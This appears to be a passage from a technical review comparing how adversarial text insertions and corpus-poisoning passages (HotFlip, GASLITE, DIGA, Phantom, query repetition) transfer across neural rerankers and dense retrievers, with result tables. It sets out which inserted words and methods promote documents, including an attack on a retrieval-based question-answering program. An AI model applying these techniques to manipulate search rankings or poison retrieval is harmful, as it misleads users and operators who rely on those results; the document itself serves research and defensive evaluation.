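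*EMPRA* also tested PAT on the TREC 2019 queries, partially replicating *Order-Disorder*. With the good imitation model, PAT raised bottom-ranked passages on MiniLM by an average of 627.1 places and moved 25.5% into the top 50, compared with 373.4 places and 10.2% in *Order-Disorder*. *EMPRA* allowed triggers of up to 12 tokens instead of six words and used a different imitation model, so its results support the existence of the effect but not its exact size.

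Bigdeli and colleagues also ran EMPRA with three other public models, which were sentence-embedding models trained on question answering or similar data. With these, EMPRA moved between 45.4% and 47.6% of bottom-ranked passages into MiniLM's top ten, about as many as with the 200-query imitation. The independent BERT ranker gave the lowest share, 35.1%, even though it was the best of the four public models at ranking MS MARCO passages. Bigdeli and colleagues suggest that the gap between imitations and public models may be too small to justify building imitations when targets change often. That is reasonable for mean rank change, which was between 884 and 948 places for all six sources. The gap is harder to dismiss for the top ten, and none of the four public models did better there than inserting the query, which moved 47.8% of passages into the top ten.

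### What the imitation model contributes

The most useful evidence in *EMPRA* for choosing a source is a test on two more cross-encoders, ELECTRA and DistilRoBERTa. The good imitation was trained on MiniLM's result lists, not on theirs. Each cell in the table gives the share of passages that reached the top ten, first with that imitation as the source and then with the independent ranker. Because the passages are the same as before, they often start higher on the two new targets, so the fair comparison is between the two figures within each cell.

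| Method | MiniLM | ELECTRA | DistilRoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAT | 6.2% / 0.0% | 6.2% / 0.1% | 5.1% / 0.1% |
| Method of Wang and colleagues | 61.5% / 17.7% | 73.5% / 20.7% | 57.3% / 15.9% |
| IDEM | 54.3% / 29.1% | 56.3% / 27.2% | 57.3% / 27.2% |
| EMPRA | 64.9% / 35.1% | 66.8% / 35.8% | 65.1% / 33.7% |

The imitation's advantage was about the same on the other two targets as on MiniLM, which suggests that it didn't come from reproducing MiniLM's peculiarities. A likelier explanation is that all three targets were trained to rank on MS MARCO, and the imitation learned from it indirectly, through MiniLM's outputs for MS MARCO queries. The independent ranker was trained on Natural Questions and was barely better than BM25 on MS MARCO. Its MRR@10, a score based on the position of the first relevant result, was 21.0, compared with 18.4 for BM25 and 39.5 for MiniLM. In these two studies,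 the independent source was also a poor ranker for the task.

*Multi-granular Adversarial Attacks against Black-box Neural Ranking Models* (2024) offers some support by testing an imitation model trained with mismatched queries. It trained one imitation model with MS MARCO queries and another with Natural Questions queries, then used each to attack a target called RankLLM on MS MARCO. The attack using the second model still worked but was weaker, with an MRR@10 25.7% lower. Since MRR@10 normally measures ranking quality, this figure does not convert into places gained or lost.

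Other recent work avoids choosing a stand-in by learning from the target directly, as Bigdeli and colleagues did with MiniLM's rankings in *Led to Mislead*. Without that access, a fairer test of an independent source would use a strong ranker trained on MS MARCO, such as ELECTRA when the target is MiniLM. The nearest published test is in *Order-Disorder*, where triggers from an independent ranker put 2.4% of passages in MiniLM's top 50, compared with 10.2% for triggers from the matched imitation. So imitating the target can improve transfer beyond what shared training data provides, at least for PAT on MiniLM. Measuring that improvement for another method or target would require running the same trigger search on a matched imitation, an imitation of a different model and a public ranker of similar quality.

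## How the same inserted words score on five kinds of ranker

Triggers found by a search partly reflect the source model's quirks. Another way to compare rankers is to add hand-picked ordinary words to the same documents and see how each ranker scores them. Parry and colleagues did this in 2024, testing simple universal triggers on two cross-encoders (monoT5 and the BERT-type ELECTRA), the late-interaction model ColBERT, the bi-encoder TAS-B, and BM25.

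### The words and the test

On the 2019 and 2020 TREC queries, Parry and colleagues edited each of the top 1,000 BM25 results in turn. Their 21 strings were of four types:

- words from monoT5's prompt and its answers, such as "relevant:", "true" and "relevant: false"
- control strings with the same number of tokens, such as "information:" and "bar"
- near-synonyms of "relevant", such as "pertinent" and "important"
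- longer words built on "relevant", such as "relevancy" and "irrelevant".

They added one to five copies of each string at the start of the passage, at the end or at random places.

Editing every candidate gave the starting ranks the same spread on every ranker, unlike in *Led to Mislead*. The mean rise can be at most about 500 places, so a rise of 50 is about a tenth of the maximum.

### Results on the 2019 queries

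Each cell gives the mean rank change, with the success rate in brackets. The monoT5 column is for the base size.

| Text added | monoT5 | ELECTRA | ColBERT | TAS-B | BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "relevant:" | +63.6 (78%) | +6.9 (56%) | +5.3 (49%) | +4.7 (50%) | −22.0 (0%) |
| "relevant: false" | +47.4 (71%) | +3.2 (47%) | +6.8 (52%) | +9.6 (55%) | −41.1 (0%) |
| "true" | −9.1 (22%) | +1.2 (46%) | +2.4 (36%) | −0.3 (42%) | −22.0 (0%) |
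| "information:" | +57.4 (77%) | −2.1 (41%) | −10.3 (11%) | −1.1 (44%) | −2.4 (0%) |
| "pertinent" | −4.7 (41%) | +30.1 (77%) | −1.0 (24%) | +15.4 (56%) | −22.0 (0%) |
| "important" | −5.2 (26%) | +25.6 (78%) | +1.7 (36%) | +4.7 (49%) | −22.0 (0%) |
| "significant" | +11.3 (55%) | +27.1 (75%) | +2.0 (42%) | +10.8 (65%) | −22.0 (0%) |
| "irrelevant" | +30.5 (68%) | +11.5 (60%) | +2.6 (42%) | +5.9 (53%) | −22.0 (0%) |

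"relevant:" raised passages on all four neural rankers, but the rise on monoT5 was about nine times the rise on ELECTRA. The pattern was similar for the 2020 queries, where passages rose 51.2 places on monoT5, 5.4 on ELECTRA, 1.6 on ColBERT and 1.3 on TAS-B. The paper's conclusion mentions success in more than 78% of cases and rises of over 63 places. Those figures are for "relevant:" on monoT5 in 2019, which was the best result for any prompt word. Most of the other results are far lower.

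Most of the large effect of "relevant:" on monoT5 is not specific to that word. The control string "information:", which has the same number of tokens, did nearly as well on monoT5, so "relevant:" beat it by only 6.2 places. On ELECTRA the margin was 9.0 places, because the control lowered passages there. In 2020 the margins were 9.9 places on monoT5 and 5.6 on ELECTRA. The effect specific to "relevant" is therefore about as large on ELECTRA as on monoT5.

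Parry and colleagues conclude that the control strings do not generalise beyond T5, and suspect that monoT5's prompt format is involved. The results mostly agree with that conclusion. The clearest exception is "information: true", which raised passages on all four neural rankers in both years. However, it isn't a pure control because it contains one of monoT5's answer words.

The synonyms "pertinent" and "important" raised passages by 25 to 30 places on one cross-encoder, ELECTRA, but lowered them on the other, monoT5. The paper's abstract says the attacks affect BERT-type models such as ELECTRA less, which is true of the prompt words but not of these synonyms.

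The strings that worked best on one cross-encoder worked much less well on the other. In 2019, the five best strings on monoT5 raised passages by an average of 46.4 places on that model but lowered them by 3.0 on ELECTRA. ELECTRA's five best raised passages by an average of 26.6 places on ELECTRA and 5.6 on monoT5. Only seven of the 21 strings raised passages on average on all four neural rankers in 2019, and only four did so in both years: "relevant:", "relevant: false", "information: true" and "irrelevant".

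The literal meaning of the words mattered little. "relevant: false" did better than "relevant: true" on the base monoT5, and "irrelevant" raised passages by 30.5 places. In the paper's opening example, adding two copies of "true" to a passage about fleas raises monoT5's probability of relevance from 0.11 to 0.46. This example is not typical, because "true" lowered passages on the same kind of model across the full test.

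The synonyms moved passages least on ColBERT, but the control strings "information:" and "information: bar" lowered them there by 10.3 and 12.3 places. Inserting "relevancy" raised ColBERT's passages by 7.1 places on average, but only 35% of them rose, so the positive average comes from larger gains by a minority.

No string helped on BM25. Words that don't match the query only make a passage longer, which BM25 penalises. The small drop for "information:" comes only from lost ties.

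### Position and number of copies

The main weakness of this comparison is that the position and number of copies of the inserted string vary between rankers. The paper appears to report each string's strongest setting on each ranker, so the rises reflect tuning and the failures are more informative. If "pertinent" lowered passages on monoT5 even at its best setting, no other position or number of copies would have raised them on average.

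For some strings, the best setting happens to be the same on two rankers. In those cases the added text was identical, and a real transfer ratio can be worked out. Three synonyms did best on both ELECTRA and TAS-B as five copies at the end of the passage:

| Text added | ELECTRA, 2019 | TAS-B, 2019 | Transfer ratio, 2019 | Transfer ratio, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "pertinent" | +30.1 | +15.4 | 51% | 53% |
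| "significant" | +27.1 | +10.8 | 40% | 34% |
| "important" | +25.6 | +4.7 | 18% | 12% |

Here ELECTRA counts as the source. The ratios differ a lot between words with similar meanings but are fairly stable from year to year. None of the 21 strings has such a match between monoT5 and ELECTRA, so the study contains no strict transfer ratio for the two cross-encoders.

The best settings do follow a pattern. monoT5 usually responded best to text at the start, and the BERT-type rankers to text at the end. Parry and colleagues suggest that the end may be the better choice when the target is unknown. That looks doubtful for monoT5, since they also report that it consistently penalised words at the end. (There was at least one exception: "information: bar" did best at the end and raised passages by 31.6 places.)

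The pattern also seems to depend on which words are added. Tamber and Lin kept the position and number of copies the same for every model, but they inserted the query itself or its keywords. With one copy of the query in a random passage, the share reaching the top five was:

| Reranker | Query at the start | Query in the middle | Query at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM | 36.9% | 21.2% | 15.1% |
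| monoT5 base | 26.6% | 15.3% | 3.7% |
| monoT5 large | 25.6% | 14.6% | 1.9% |
| RankT5 base | 8.5% | 17.9% | 12.6% |

MiniLM is a BERT-type cross-encoder, yet it was most vulnerable to insertions at the start of a document. RankT5 is built on the same T5 model as monoT5 but trained differently, and it was least vulnerable to insertions at the start. So a ranker's family is not enough to predict where a trigger will work best. These results can't fill the gap in the 2024 comparison, because almost any ranker should reward query words to some extent.

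### monoT5 at four sizes

The same word can also have very different effects on models of the same design. Parry and colleagues ran all 21 strings on four sizes of monoT5, the largest with three billion parameters. These are the mean rank changes for the 2019 queries:

| Text added | Small | Base | Large | 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "relevant:" | +12.8 | +63.6 | +14.8 | −4.3 |
| "information:" | +111.7 | +57.4 | −4.3 | +6.2 |
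| "information: bar" | +22.1 | +31.6 | +28.2 | +21.5 |
| "information: baz" | +11.4 | +31.0 | +8.6 | +62.1 |
| "important" | −1.7 | −5.2 | +0.8 | +42.3 |
| "significant" | +1.9 | +11.3 | +0.4 | +5.3 |

The best setting for "relevant:" is five copies at the start for the small, base and large models alike, so these three figures are strictly comparable. With the base model as the source, the transfer ratio is 20% to the small model and 23% to the large one, but on the 2020 queries the ratios are 6% and 55%. A ratio from a single set of queries can therefore be far off, even within one model family.

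The first row shows little effect on the largest model, 3B, but other insertions raised passages on it, so an audit that tested only the prompt words would have wrongly judged it safe. "important" raised passages by 42.3 places on the 3B model, though it did almost nothing on the large model and lowered passages on the two smaller ones. The nonsense string "information: baz" raised passages on the 3B model by 62.1 places, nearly as much as "relevant:" did on the base model.

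Tamber and Lin also found that larger models weren't consistently more resistant. Putting the query at the start of a random passage worked about equally well on the base and large versions of monoT5. When the passage was made of random words instead, it reached the top five in 33.8% of cases on the base model and 44.5% on the large one.

Model size may not be the cause of these differences. The comparison has only one trained model of each size, and two models of the same size trained from different random starting points might also differ. Separating the effect of size from that of the starting point would require several training runs per size.

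### Effect on the first ten results

A mean rise over 1,000 candidates mostly reflects passages that users never reach. Parry and colleagues therefore also measured the share of relevant passages in the top ten in a worst case, where only non-relevant passages carry an added string, and a best case, where only relevant ones do. Each altered passage gets the string that moves it most.

| Ranker, 2019 queries | Worst case | No edits | Best case |
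|---|---|---|---|
| monoT5 | 74% | 79% | 85% |
| ELECTRA | 77% | 80% | 83% |
| ColBERT | 74% | 77% | 82% |
| TAS-B | 75% | 78% | 82% |
| BM25 | 60% | 60% | 60% |

In the worst case, monoT5 loses about one relevant result for every two pages of ten. The other neural rankers lose three percentage points each. The gap is much smaller than the mean rank changes for "relevant:" would suggest, partly because each passage gets its own best string here, so a ranker unaffected by "relevant:" can still be affected by another string. Each string is chosen using the ranker's output for that passage, so these figures are an upper limit on the damage and do not measure transfer.

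### Prepended summaries

In this comparison, prepended summary sentences were the one kind of edit that helped on BM25 as well as on both cross-encoders. Parry and colleagues had the language models Alpaca and ChatGPT write them. The table gives mean rank changes for these summaries and for the same models' paraphrases of whole passages, with 2019 figures first and 2020 figures in brackets.

| Edit | monoT5 | ELECTRA | ColBERT | TAS-B | BM25 |
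|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary by Alpaca | +2.9 (+2.5) | +4.0 (+3.2) | 0.0 (−0.2) | +1.7 (+1.3) | +3.9 (+3.9) |
| Summary by ChatGPT | +1.9 (+0.6) | +3.0 (+2.4) | −2.0 (−1.8) | +0.1 (−0.2) | +3.0 (+2.4) |
| Paraphrase by Alpaca | +2.4 (+1.9) | +4.1 (+3.8) | +1.3 (+1.0) | +0.4 (0.0) | −14.9 (−13.6) |
| Paraphrase by ChatGPT | +3.0 (+2.2) | +2.6 (+1.9) | +1.3 (+0.2) | +1.3 (+0.5) | −27.1 (−26.9) |

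The gain on BM25 probably occurs because a summary repeats the passage's key terms, some of which are also in the query. A paraphrase can replace those terms, so BM25 no longer matches them to the query.

The gains were small but more even across rankers than those from single words. Alpaca's summaries raised passages by 2.2 to 3.3 places on all four sizes of monoT5 on the 2019 data. A caption in the paper indicates that these edits covered only the top 100 results, so the figures are not directly comparable with those for the 21 strings. The researchers chose their language-model instructions in a pilot on 2019 data, so the 2020 results are the fairer test.

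As results for rewritten documents, they show that one procedure can work on several rankers, but give no evidence about any fixed phrase.

### One query word on BERT and monoT5

*One Word is Enough* (Karmakar, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tests the insertion of a single word, called the query centre, on a BERT ranker and the base monoT5, using the 2019 and 2020 queries and the top 100 BM25 candidates. Karmakar, Saha and colleagues represent each query word as a vector, average the vectors, and pick the vocabulary word closest to the average. The trigger is therefore specific to each query, but the word need not appear in the query.

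They applied the word in three ways. The first puts it at the start of the passage. The second replaces the most similar word in the passage with it. The third uses the ranker's gradients to find 20 promising positions, tries the word at each and keeps the version with the highest score. For comparison, they also ran PRADA, the synonym-swapping attack, with white-box access to each ranker. The table gives success rates, with the mean rank change in brackets.

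| Edit | BERT, 2019 | monoT5, 2019 | BERT, 2020 | monoT5, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word at the start | 56.6% (8.2) | 57.5% (9.2) | 44.2% (4.2) | 50.2% (5.6) |
| Word replaces a similar one | 38.1% (4.6) | 53.8% (7.5) | 30.9% (2.1) | 45.5% (4.3) |
| Word at the best position found | 91.0% (13.0) | 65.2% (11.8) | 87.1% (9.5) | 59.5% (8.0) |
| PRADA | 96.7% (17.8) | 69.8% (11.6) | 97.7% (20.1) | 59.6% (7.4) |

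Karmakar and colleagues made and scored the edits separately on each ranker. They never tested BERT-tuned edits on monoT5, or the reverse. The 91% success rate in the paper's abstract is therefore a white-box result on BERT and does not measure transfer.

The first two methods are more useful here because they don't use the ranker. They would make the same edit to a passage for a given query whichever ranker is the target, so the two columns come close to a test of one fixed edit on both rankers. With the word at the start, the success rates on BERT and monoT5 were within one percentage point of each other in 2019 and within six in 2020. The two columns may not cover exactly the same passages, though. If they did, the average similarity between original and edited passages should be the same for both rankers, but it differs slightly.

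Similar success on both rankers is not very surprising for a word so close to the query's meaning. The study has no random-word control and did not test the edits on BM25, so it can't show how much of the gain comes from ordinary word matching. Using the ranker's gradients to choose the word's position added 34 percentage points on BERT in 2019 and only 8 on monoT5. Much of BERT's vulnerability therefore depends on finding the right position, and whether that position would also work on monoT5 is untested.

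### Which documents move

Karmakar and colleagues also split the 2019 success rates by starting rank. Passages at about ranks 40 to 80 of 100 were the easiest to promote. They suggest this is because passages near the top already score about as high as they can, while those at the bottom are too far from the query's topic for one word to help.

Parry and colleagues found something similar in their longer lists, where five copies of "relevant" moved passages at ranks 500 to 700 more than those in the first 200. This is partly because a passage near the top has fewer places to gain. The two results also use different measures and cover different ranks. The whole list in the 2026 study would fit into the first 200 places of the 2024 list, so the meaning of "mid-ranked" depends on the number of candidates.

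Stronger edits can raise even passages that already rank near the top. Karmakar and colleagues left the first ten results out of their breakdown because they considered them unlikely to rise further. But when Tamber and Lin put the query at the start of passages that the large monoT5 had ranked fifth, 71.1% moved to first place, compared with 4.5% of random passages given the same edit. Results for a trigger should therefore be split by starting rank on the target ranker, because a passage in the middle of the source ranker's list may be near the top or bottom of the target's.

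## Transfer to dense retrievers

Most of the attacks studied against dense retrievers insert whole adversarial passages into a collection, and very few add a phrase to an existing document. Many of the inserted passages reach the top results of the source model, but they almost never reach the top results of another retriever. The few exceptions are mostly texts that contain words from the query.

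### What passages can show about added phrases

A passage gives the search more freedom than a trigger does. In a typical experiment the search chooses all 50 tokens of the passage, and the passage's vector depends on nothing else. A trigger has to share the vector with the document's own text. Some retrievers, including one called Contriever, average the vectors of all tokens to get the document's vector. If we ignore how the trigger changes the vectors of the words around it, adding m trigger tokens to a document of n tokens changes the score for query q by about

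Δs ≈ m / (n + m) · (q · t − q · d)

Here t is the average vector of the trigger's tokens and d is the document's vector before the edit. Five tokens added to a 75-token passage have a weight of 5/80, or about 6%. Under this formula, a trigger helps only if it matches the query better than the document does, so the same phrase can raise an irrelevant document and lower a relevant one.

If a 50-token passage fails on another retriever, a shorter phrase from the same search will probably do little there either. But triggers can still produce small gains even if no passage succeeds, such as the average rise of 10.8 places that "significant" produced on TAS-B. This is because a passage usually counts as a success only if it enters the top 5 or top 20 of a whole collection, while a document that already ranks 60th can gain places from a slight rise in its score.

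### HotFlip passages on BERT-type retrievers

*Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval* (Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas, 2025) repeated a 2023 experiment by Zhong and colleagues and added a test of transfer between models. The attack sorts a dataset's training queries into clusters and runs HotFlip once per cluster to search for a passage whose vector is similar, on average, to the vectors of the cluster's queries. Zhong and colleagues had shown that such passages also work on other datasets, but only with the same retriever.

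The 2025 study used seven bi-encoders: Contriever, a version of it fine-tuned on MS MARCO (Contriever-MS), two versions of DPR, ANCE, TAS-B and Dragon+. For each source model, the researchers made 10 or 50 passages from Natural Questions training queries and added them to that dataset's 2.7 million passages. They ran 3,452 test queries on all seven models. A query counted as a success if at least one added passage appeared in its top 20 results.

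With 50 passages, the researchers' own version of the search succeeded for 99.4% of queries on Contriever, 95.4% on Contriever-MS, 43.4% on ANCE, and 31.5% and 12.0% on the two DPR models. When they tested the passages on a different retriever, most success rates were 0.0% and the rest were minimal. They report the same outcome on MS MARCO. Transfer was minimal even between closely related models, such as Contriever and its fine-tuned version or the two DPR models.

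One reason may be that the search exploits features of a single model. All seven retrievers score by dot product, which grows with the length of the document's vector. In a related experiment, Li and colleagues (2025) found that passages made for Contriever had vectors averaging 8.51 in length, compared with 1.69 for ordinary passages. For Dragon+, the averages were 70.87 and 65.65. If a passage ranks highly because Contriever gives it an unusually long vector, there is no obvious reason why another model would also give it a long vector.

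*Phantom* gives earlier evidence from a narrower attack, which aims to have a single passage retrieved whenever a query contains a chosen name. (The paper calls that name the "trigger", a different use of the word.) In the main tests, the passage reached Contriever's top five for 89% to 100% of the queries with the name. A passage made for Contriever reached the top five 16% of the time on Contriever-MS and never on DPR or ANCE.

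The same researchers also tried passages made on Contriever against ChatRTX, an Nvidia program that answers questions from a user's own files. They did not know which retriever ChatRTX used, but the program retrieved the passage in both demonstrations. This is weak evidence of transfer, because the paper shows individual examples and gives no success rate. In one demonstration, the passage also contained "Xbox", the chosen name in the query.

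### LLM-based retrievers

Many newer dense retrievers are built on large language models instead of BERT. The largest transfer test on them is in *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (Li, Eustratiadis et al., April 2026), which applied the same HotFlip attack to eight models. Two were encoder-only models, Contriever-MS (which the paper calls Contriever) and BGE-M3. The other six were LLM-based, including three that specialise in queries that need reasoning.

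For each source, the researchers used training queries to make 10 or 50 passages of 50 tokens each, then tested them on separate queries. They used Natural Questions, MS MARCO and HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles. The collections contain between 2.7 and 8.8 million passages, and the researchers searched every passage, without the shortcuts that large systems often use. The table shows white-box results with 50 passages, measured as the share of queries with at least one of them in the top 20.

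| Retriever | Size | Underlying LLM | Natural Questions | MS MARCO | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever-MS | 110M | None | 94.8% | 89.3% | 99.5% |
| BGE-M3 | 561M | None | 21.2% | 6.1% | 55.0% |
| Qwen3-Embedding | 8B | Qwen3 | 5.2% | 0.3% | 11.0% |
| Linq | 7B | Mistral | 14.8% | 0.7% | 43.8% |
| GTE | 7B | Qwen2 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ReasonIR | 8B | Not given | 3.8% | 0.1% | 0.7% |
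| DIVER | 4B | Not given | 20.7% | 8.4% | 13.5% |
| ReasonEmbed | 8B | Qwen3 | 11.9% | 10.1% | 24.1% |

The LLM-based models were much harder to attack than Contriever-MS, but not all were harder to attack than BGE-M3. On MS MARCO, for example, attacks succeeded more often against DIVER and ReasonEmbed than against BGE-M3. Smaller Qwen3-Embedding models were generally more vulnerable than larger ones. On HotpotQA, the attack success rate was 25.1% for the 0.6-billion-parameter version and 11.0% for the 8-billion one, but on Natural Questions the 4-billion version was slightly more resistant than the largest.

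Li and colleagues (2026) tested the 50 passages from each source model on every other model, using all three datasets. Every success rate was below 1%. The paper does not report rates for individual source-target pairs, so readers cannot distinguish a pair at 0.9% from one at zero. On Natural Questions, a rate just below 1% would mean 34 successful queries, compared with about one if the results were ordered randomly. The study therefore does not rule out a small transfer effect for some pairs.

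GTE's passages failed on GTE itself, so their failure on other models is not evidence about transfer. The same is true of Qwen3-Embedding, Linq and ReasonIR on MS MARCO and of ReasonIR on HotpotQA, where the white-box rates were below 1%. Excluding these cases leaves 17 of the 24 combinations of source and dataset, or 119 of the 168 transfer tests, since each combination has seven targets.

Those 119 are still strong evidence. Passages generated using Contriever-MS succeeded for 89% to 99% of queries on that model and for less than 1% on every other model. Passages generated using other models were just as unlikely to succeed on Contriever-MS, even though it was by far the easiest model to attack with white-box access. An operator therefore can't use a retriever's white-box vulnerability to predict how it will respond to passages from other models.

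Qwen3-Embedding and ReasonEmbed are the most clearly related pair, since both use the Qwen3 language model as their backbone. On HotpotQA, ReasonEmbed's passages succeeded for 24.1% of queries on ReasonEmbed but for less than 1% on Qwen3-Embedding, so they kept at most about 4% of their effect. Qwen3-Embedding's passages kept at most about 9% of theirs on ReasonEmbed. A shared backbone was clearly not enough for this attack to transfer. GTE uses the earlier Qwen2, but it adds little to the comparison because the attack never worked on it.

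Shared training data is harder to assess. Contriever-MS was fine-tuned on MS MARCO, but the paper does not list the other models' training data, and GTE's developers have not published its training data. The study therefore can't show whether two LLM-based retrievers with the same training data would be vulnerable to the same passages.

The results apply to an attacker with no access to the target. Li and colleagues (2026) left out imitation models because a poor imitation would make the target look safer than it is, and good ones are expensive to train for models of this size. They regard attacks through imitation models as an open threat. On cross-encoders, triggers from a good imitation worked much better than triggers from an independent ranker, so an operator whose system allows unlimited queries should not take the near-zero rates here as reassurance.

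### Texts with recognisable words

The other two transfer studies report more success, and both used texts that depended less on one model's gradients. *Tricking Retrievers with Influential Tokens* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced DIGA, which repeatedly recombines candidate passages and keeps those that score best on the source model. It requires that model's vectors but not its gradients. DIGA favours words that are distinctive within the collection, so its passages often contain important words from the queries.

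The source model was GTR-base, a bi-encoder, and the collection was NFCorpus, which has about 3,600 medical documents and 323 test queries. The researchers added 50 passages from each of three methods: HotFlip, DIGA and Vec2Text (a model that turns a vector back into readable text). The table gives the share of queries with at least one added passage in the top 20.

| Method | GTR-base (source) | ANCE | DPR | BM25 |
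|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotFlip | 71.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Vec2Text | 38.7% | 9.2% | 0.6% | 1.5% |
| DIGA | 44.3% | 7.3% | 0.4% | 2.9% |

HotFlip was the strongest method on the source model, but it was the only one that did not transfer at all. The other two methods kept between a sixth and a quarter of their source-model success when transferred to ANCE, but almost none when transferred to DPR.

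The paper describes DIGA's transfer to BM25 as "excellent" and explains it by the query words in the passages. The explanation is plausible, but 2.9% is only about nine queries, compared with about five for Vec2Text. The collection is also so small that chance matters. With 50 added passages among 3,683 documents, a random order would put at least one of them in the top 20 for

1 − (3,633 / 3,683)²⁰ ≈ 24%

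of queries. Real rankers do not order documents randomly, and they usually put nonsense near the bottom. Even so, all the transfer rates in the table are well below 24%, and without a control such as random words from the same collection, we can't tell how much the optimisation contributed.

DIGA's passages also did poorly on other datasets when the retriever stayed the same. The best result was 1.8%, for passages made on financial questions and tested on scientific papers. DIGA chooses words that are distinctive in one collection and may be rare in another. The attack in *Phantom* transferred fully between datasets, but it covers only queries containing one name, which is the same in every dataset.

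Li and Lupart (2025), in *Unsupervised Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Continuous Space for Dense Retrieval*, started from the document that ranked first for a query and generated a text with different words but a similar vector. Their method does not use the query. They used the bi-encoder SimLM as the source model and tested the texts on DPR, ColBERTv2, the LLM-based ranker RankLLaMA and a cross-encoder from the SimLM family. On most datasets, their texts succeeded more often on these targets than HotFlip's did.

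However, they count a text as successful if it ranks above the query's lowest-ranked relevant document. The TREC 2019 queries have 95 relevant documents each on average, so the lowest one may be very far down the list. Natural Questions has only 1.2 per query, which makes the same test much stricter. The white-box results on SimLM show the difference. Each cell gives the success rate, followed by the share of queries for which the text ranked in the top ten.

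| Text | TREC 2019 | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise added to the document's token vectors | 73.5% / 2.3% | 6.3% / 3.0% |
| 30% of the document's words replaced at random | 73.6% / 14.7% | 17.7% / 21.7% |
| HotFlip | 89.9% / 68.2% | 55.7% / 77.3% |
| Li and Lupart's method | 98.4% / 43.4% | 41.7% / 49.0% |

On TREC 2019, random noise reached a success rate of 73.5%, although almost none of its texts made the top ten. A transfer rate of 70% on this measure could therefore mean very little.

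The random-replacement texts transferred best, even though they were among the weakest on the source model. Li and Lupart do not consider them a useful attack because they resemble the original document too closely, and the aim was to promote nonsense. They are still the study's most informative result about transfer, because they kept 70% of the words of a document that already ranked first, and those ordinary words carried over to other models better than anything either optimised method produced.

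### A phrase appended to fixed text

*GASLITEing the Retrieval* (Ben-Tov and Sharif, 2024) reports the closest published test to adding a trigger to an existing document. Its method, GASLITE, appends a 100-token trigger to a given statement and leaves the statement unchanged. The combined text still enters the collection as a new passage, and the trigger may well be longer than the statement, so it affects the vector far more than a five-word trigger on a web page would. But Ben-Tov and Sharif also tested the statement alone, providing a before-and-after comparison that most studies of adversarial passages lack.

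They targeted about 50 MS MARCO queries one at a time, in a collection of 8.8 million passages, on nine bi-encoders. The statement alone never reached the top ten. The table shows how often it did with three kinds of added text. (MiniLM here is a bi-encoder, not the cross-encoder from the earlier sections.)

| Retriever | Similarity | The query, repeated | HotFlip trigger | GASLITE trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
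| E5 | Cosine | 58.8% | 35.3% | 100% |
| MiniLM | Cosine | 33.3% | 100% | 100% |
| GTR-T5 | Cosine | 56.9% | 27.5% | 100% |
| MPNet, cosine version | Cosine | 33.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Arctic | Cosine | 90.2% | 100% | 100% |
| Contriever | Dot product | 96.1% | 49.0% | 100% |
| Contriever-MS | Dot product | 58.8% | 72.5% | 100% |
| ANCE | Dot product | 30.6% | 100% | 100% |
| MPNet, dot-product version | Dot product | 45.1% | 98.0% | 100% |

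The researchers made the HotFlip and GASLITE triggers separately for each retriever, so those columns measure white-box susceptibility, not transfer. Repeating the query requires no model, so that column comes close to testing one fixed edit on nine retrievers. The edit worked on all nine, with top-ten rates from 31% to 96%. No text produced by search in the other studies transferred nearly as widely.

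This works only when the attacker knows the query. In a second experiment, Ben-Tov and Sharif targeted unseen queries about a concept such as Harry Potter, using ten passages per concept. Filling the passages with sample queries about the concept failed on every model outside the Contriever family. GASLITE reached the top ten for more than half of the unseen queries on six of the nine models, and on the Contriever models a single passage was enough for every unseen query. In the experiment closest to a universal trigger, where queries could be about anything, even 100 passages succeeded for only 5% to 20% of queries on most models, despite white-box access.

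GASLITE's results suggest that low white-box HotFlip rates on LLM-based retrievers, including GTE's 0%, partly reflect a weak search. When targeting one known query at a time, GASLITE reached the top ten for every query on the smallest Qwen3-Embedding and on Stella, a 1.5-billion-parameter retriever built on Qwen2. However, this task is easier than promoting passages for thousands of unseen queries, and neither model was in the main HotFlip comparison. The results also don't show whether passages from a stronger search would transfer better, since they might fit the source model more closely.

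Ben-Tov and Sharif found that retrievers were more vulnerable if they used the dot product rather than cosine similarity, which ignores vector length, and if their document vectors pointed in similar directions. On MS MARCO, Li and colleagues (2026) also found a correlation of 0.91 between the average similarity of a model's document vectors and the success of the attack. That correlation covers only seven retrievers and depends heavily on three of them, because success rates on the other four were close to zero. Both findings concern white-box attacks and do not show that such models are more vulnerable to transferred triggers.

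HotFlip produces a list of tokens, but a search system receives text and splits it into tokens again, often differently. Ben-Tov and Sharif found that this was the main reason HotFlip did worse than simple query repetition on some models. The same mismatch can affect transfer tests, because a passage that fails on the target may also fail on its source after being saved as text. Rerunning the saved text on the source distinguishes this problem from a failure to transfer. The risk is probably greatest between models with different vocabularies. For example, the passages HotFlip produced for DIVER mixed fragments of English, Chinese, German and Turkish, while Contriever-MS has a mainly English vocabulary.

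### Why the findings differ

The table below lists the tests in which both source and target were bi-encoders. The rates for *Phantom* on its source come from the main tests. The rates for the 2025 reproduction cover five of the seven sources.

| Study | Source and target | Texts added | Success means | On the source | On the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues (2025) | All pairs of seven models | 50 among 2.7 million | Top 20 | 12% to 99% | Mostly 0.0% |
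| Li and colleagues (2026) | All pairs of eight models | 50 among 2.7 to 8.8 million | Top 20 | 0% to 99.5% | Below 1% |
| *Phantom* | Contriever to Contriever-MS | One | Top 5 | 89% to 100% | 16% |
| *Phantom* | Contriever to DPR and ANCE | One | Top 5 | 89% to 100% | 0% |
| Wang and colleagues (2025), DIGA | GTR-base to ANCE and DPR | 50 among 3,600 | Top 20 | 44.3% | 7.3% and 0.4% |

The type of text explains much of the difference in transfer. The experiment on NFCorpus kept the source, targets, collection and number of passages constant, and only the HotFlip passages failed completely. Vocabulary seems to matter more than fluency. Vec2Text produced the most natural passages and DIGA's were much less fluent, but both sets transferred about equally well. The random-replacement texts were less natural than Li and Lupart's but transferred better, which counts against Li and Lupart's suggestion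 that their texts transferred better than HotFlip's because they read more naturally.

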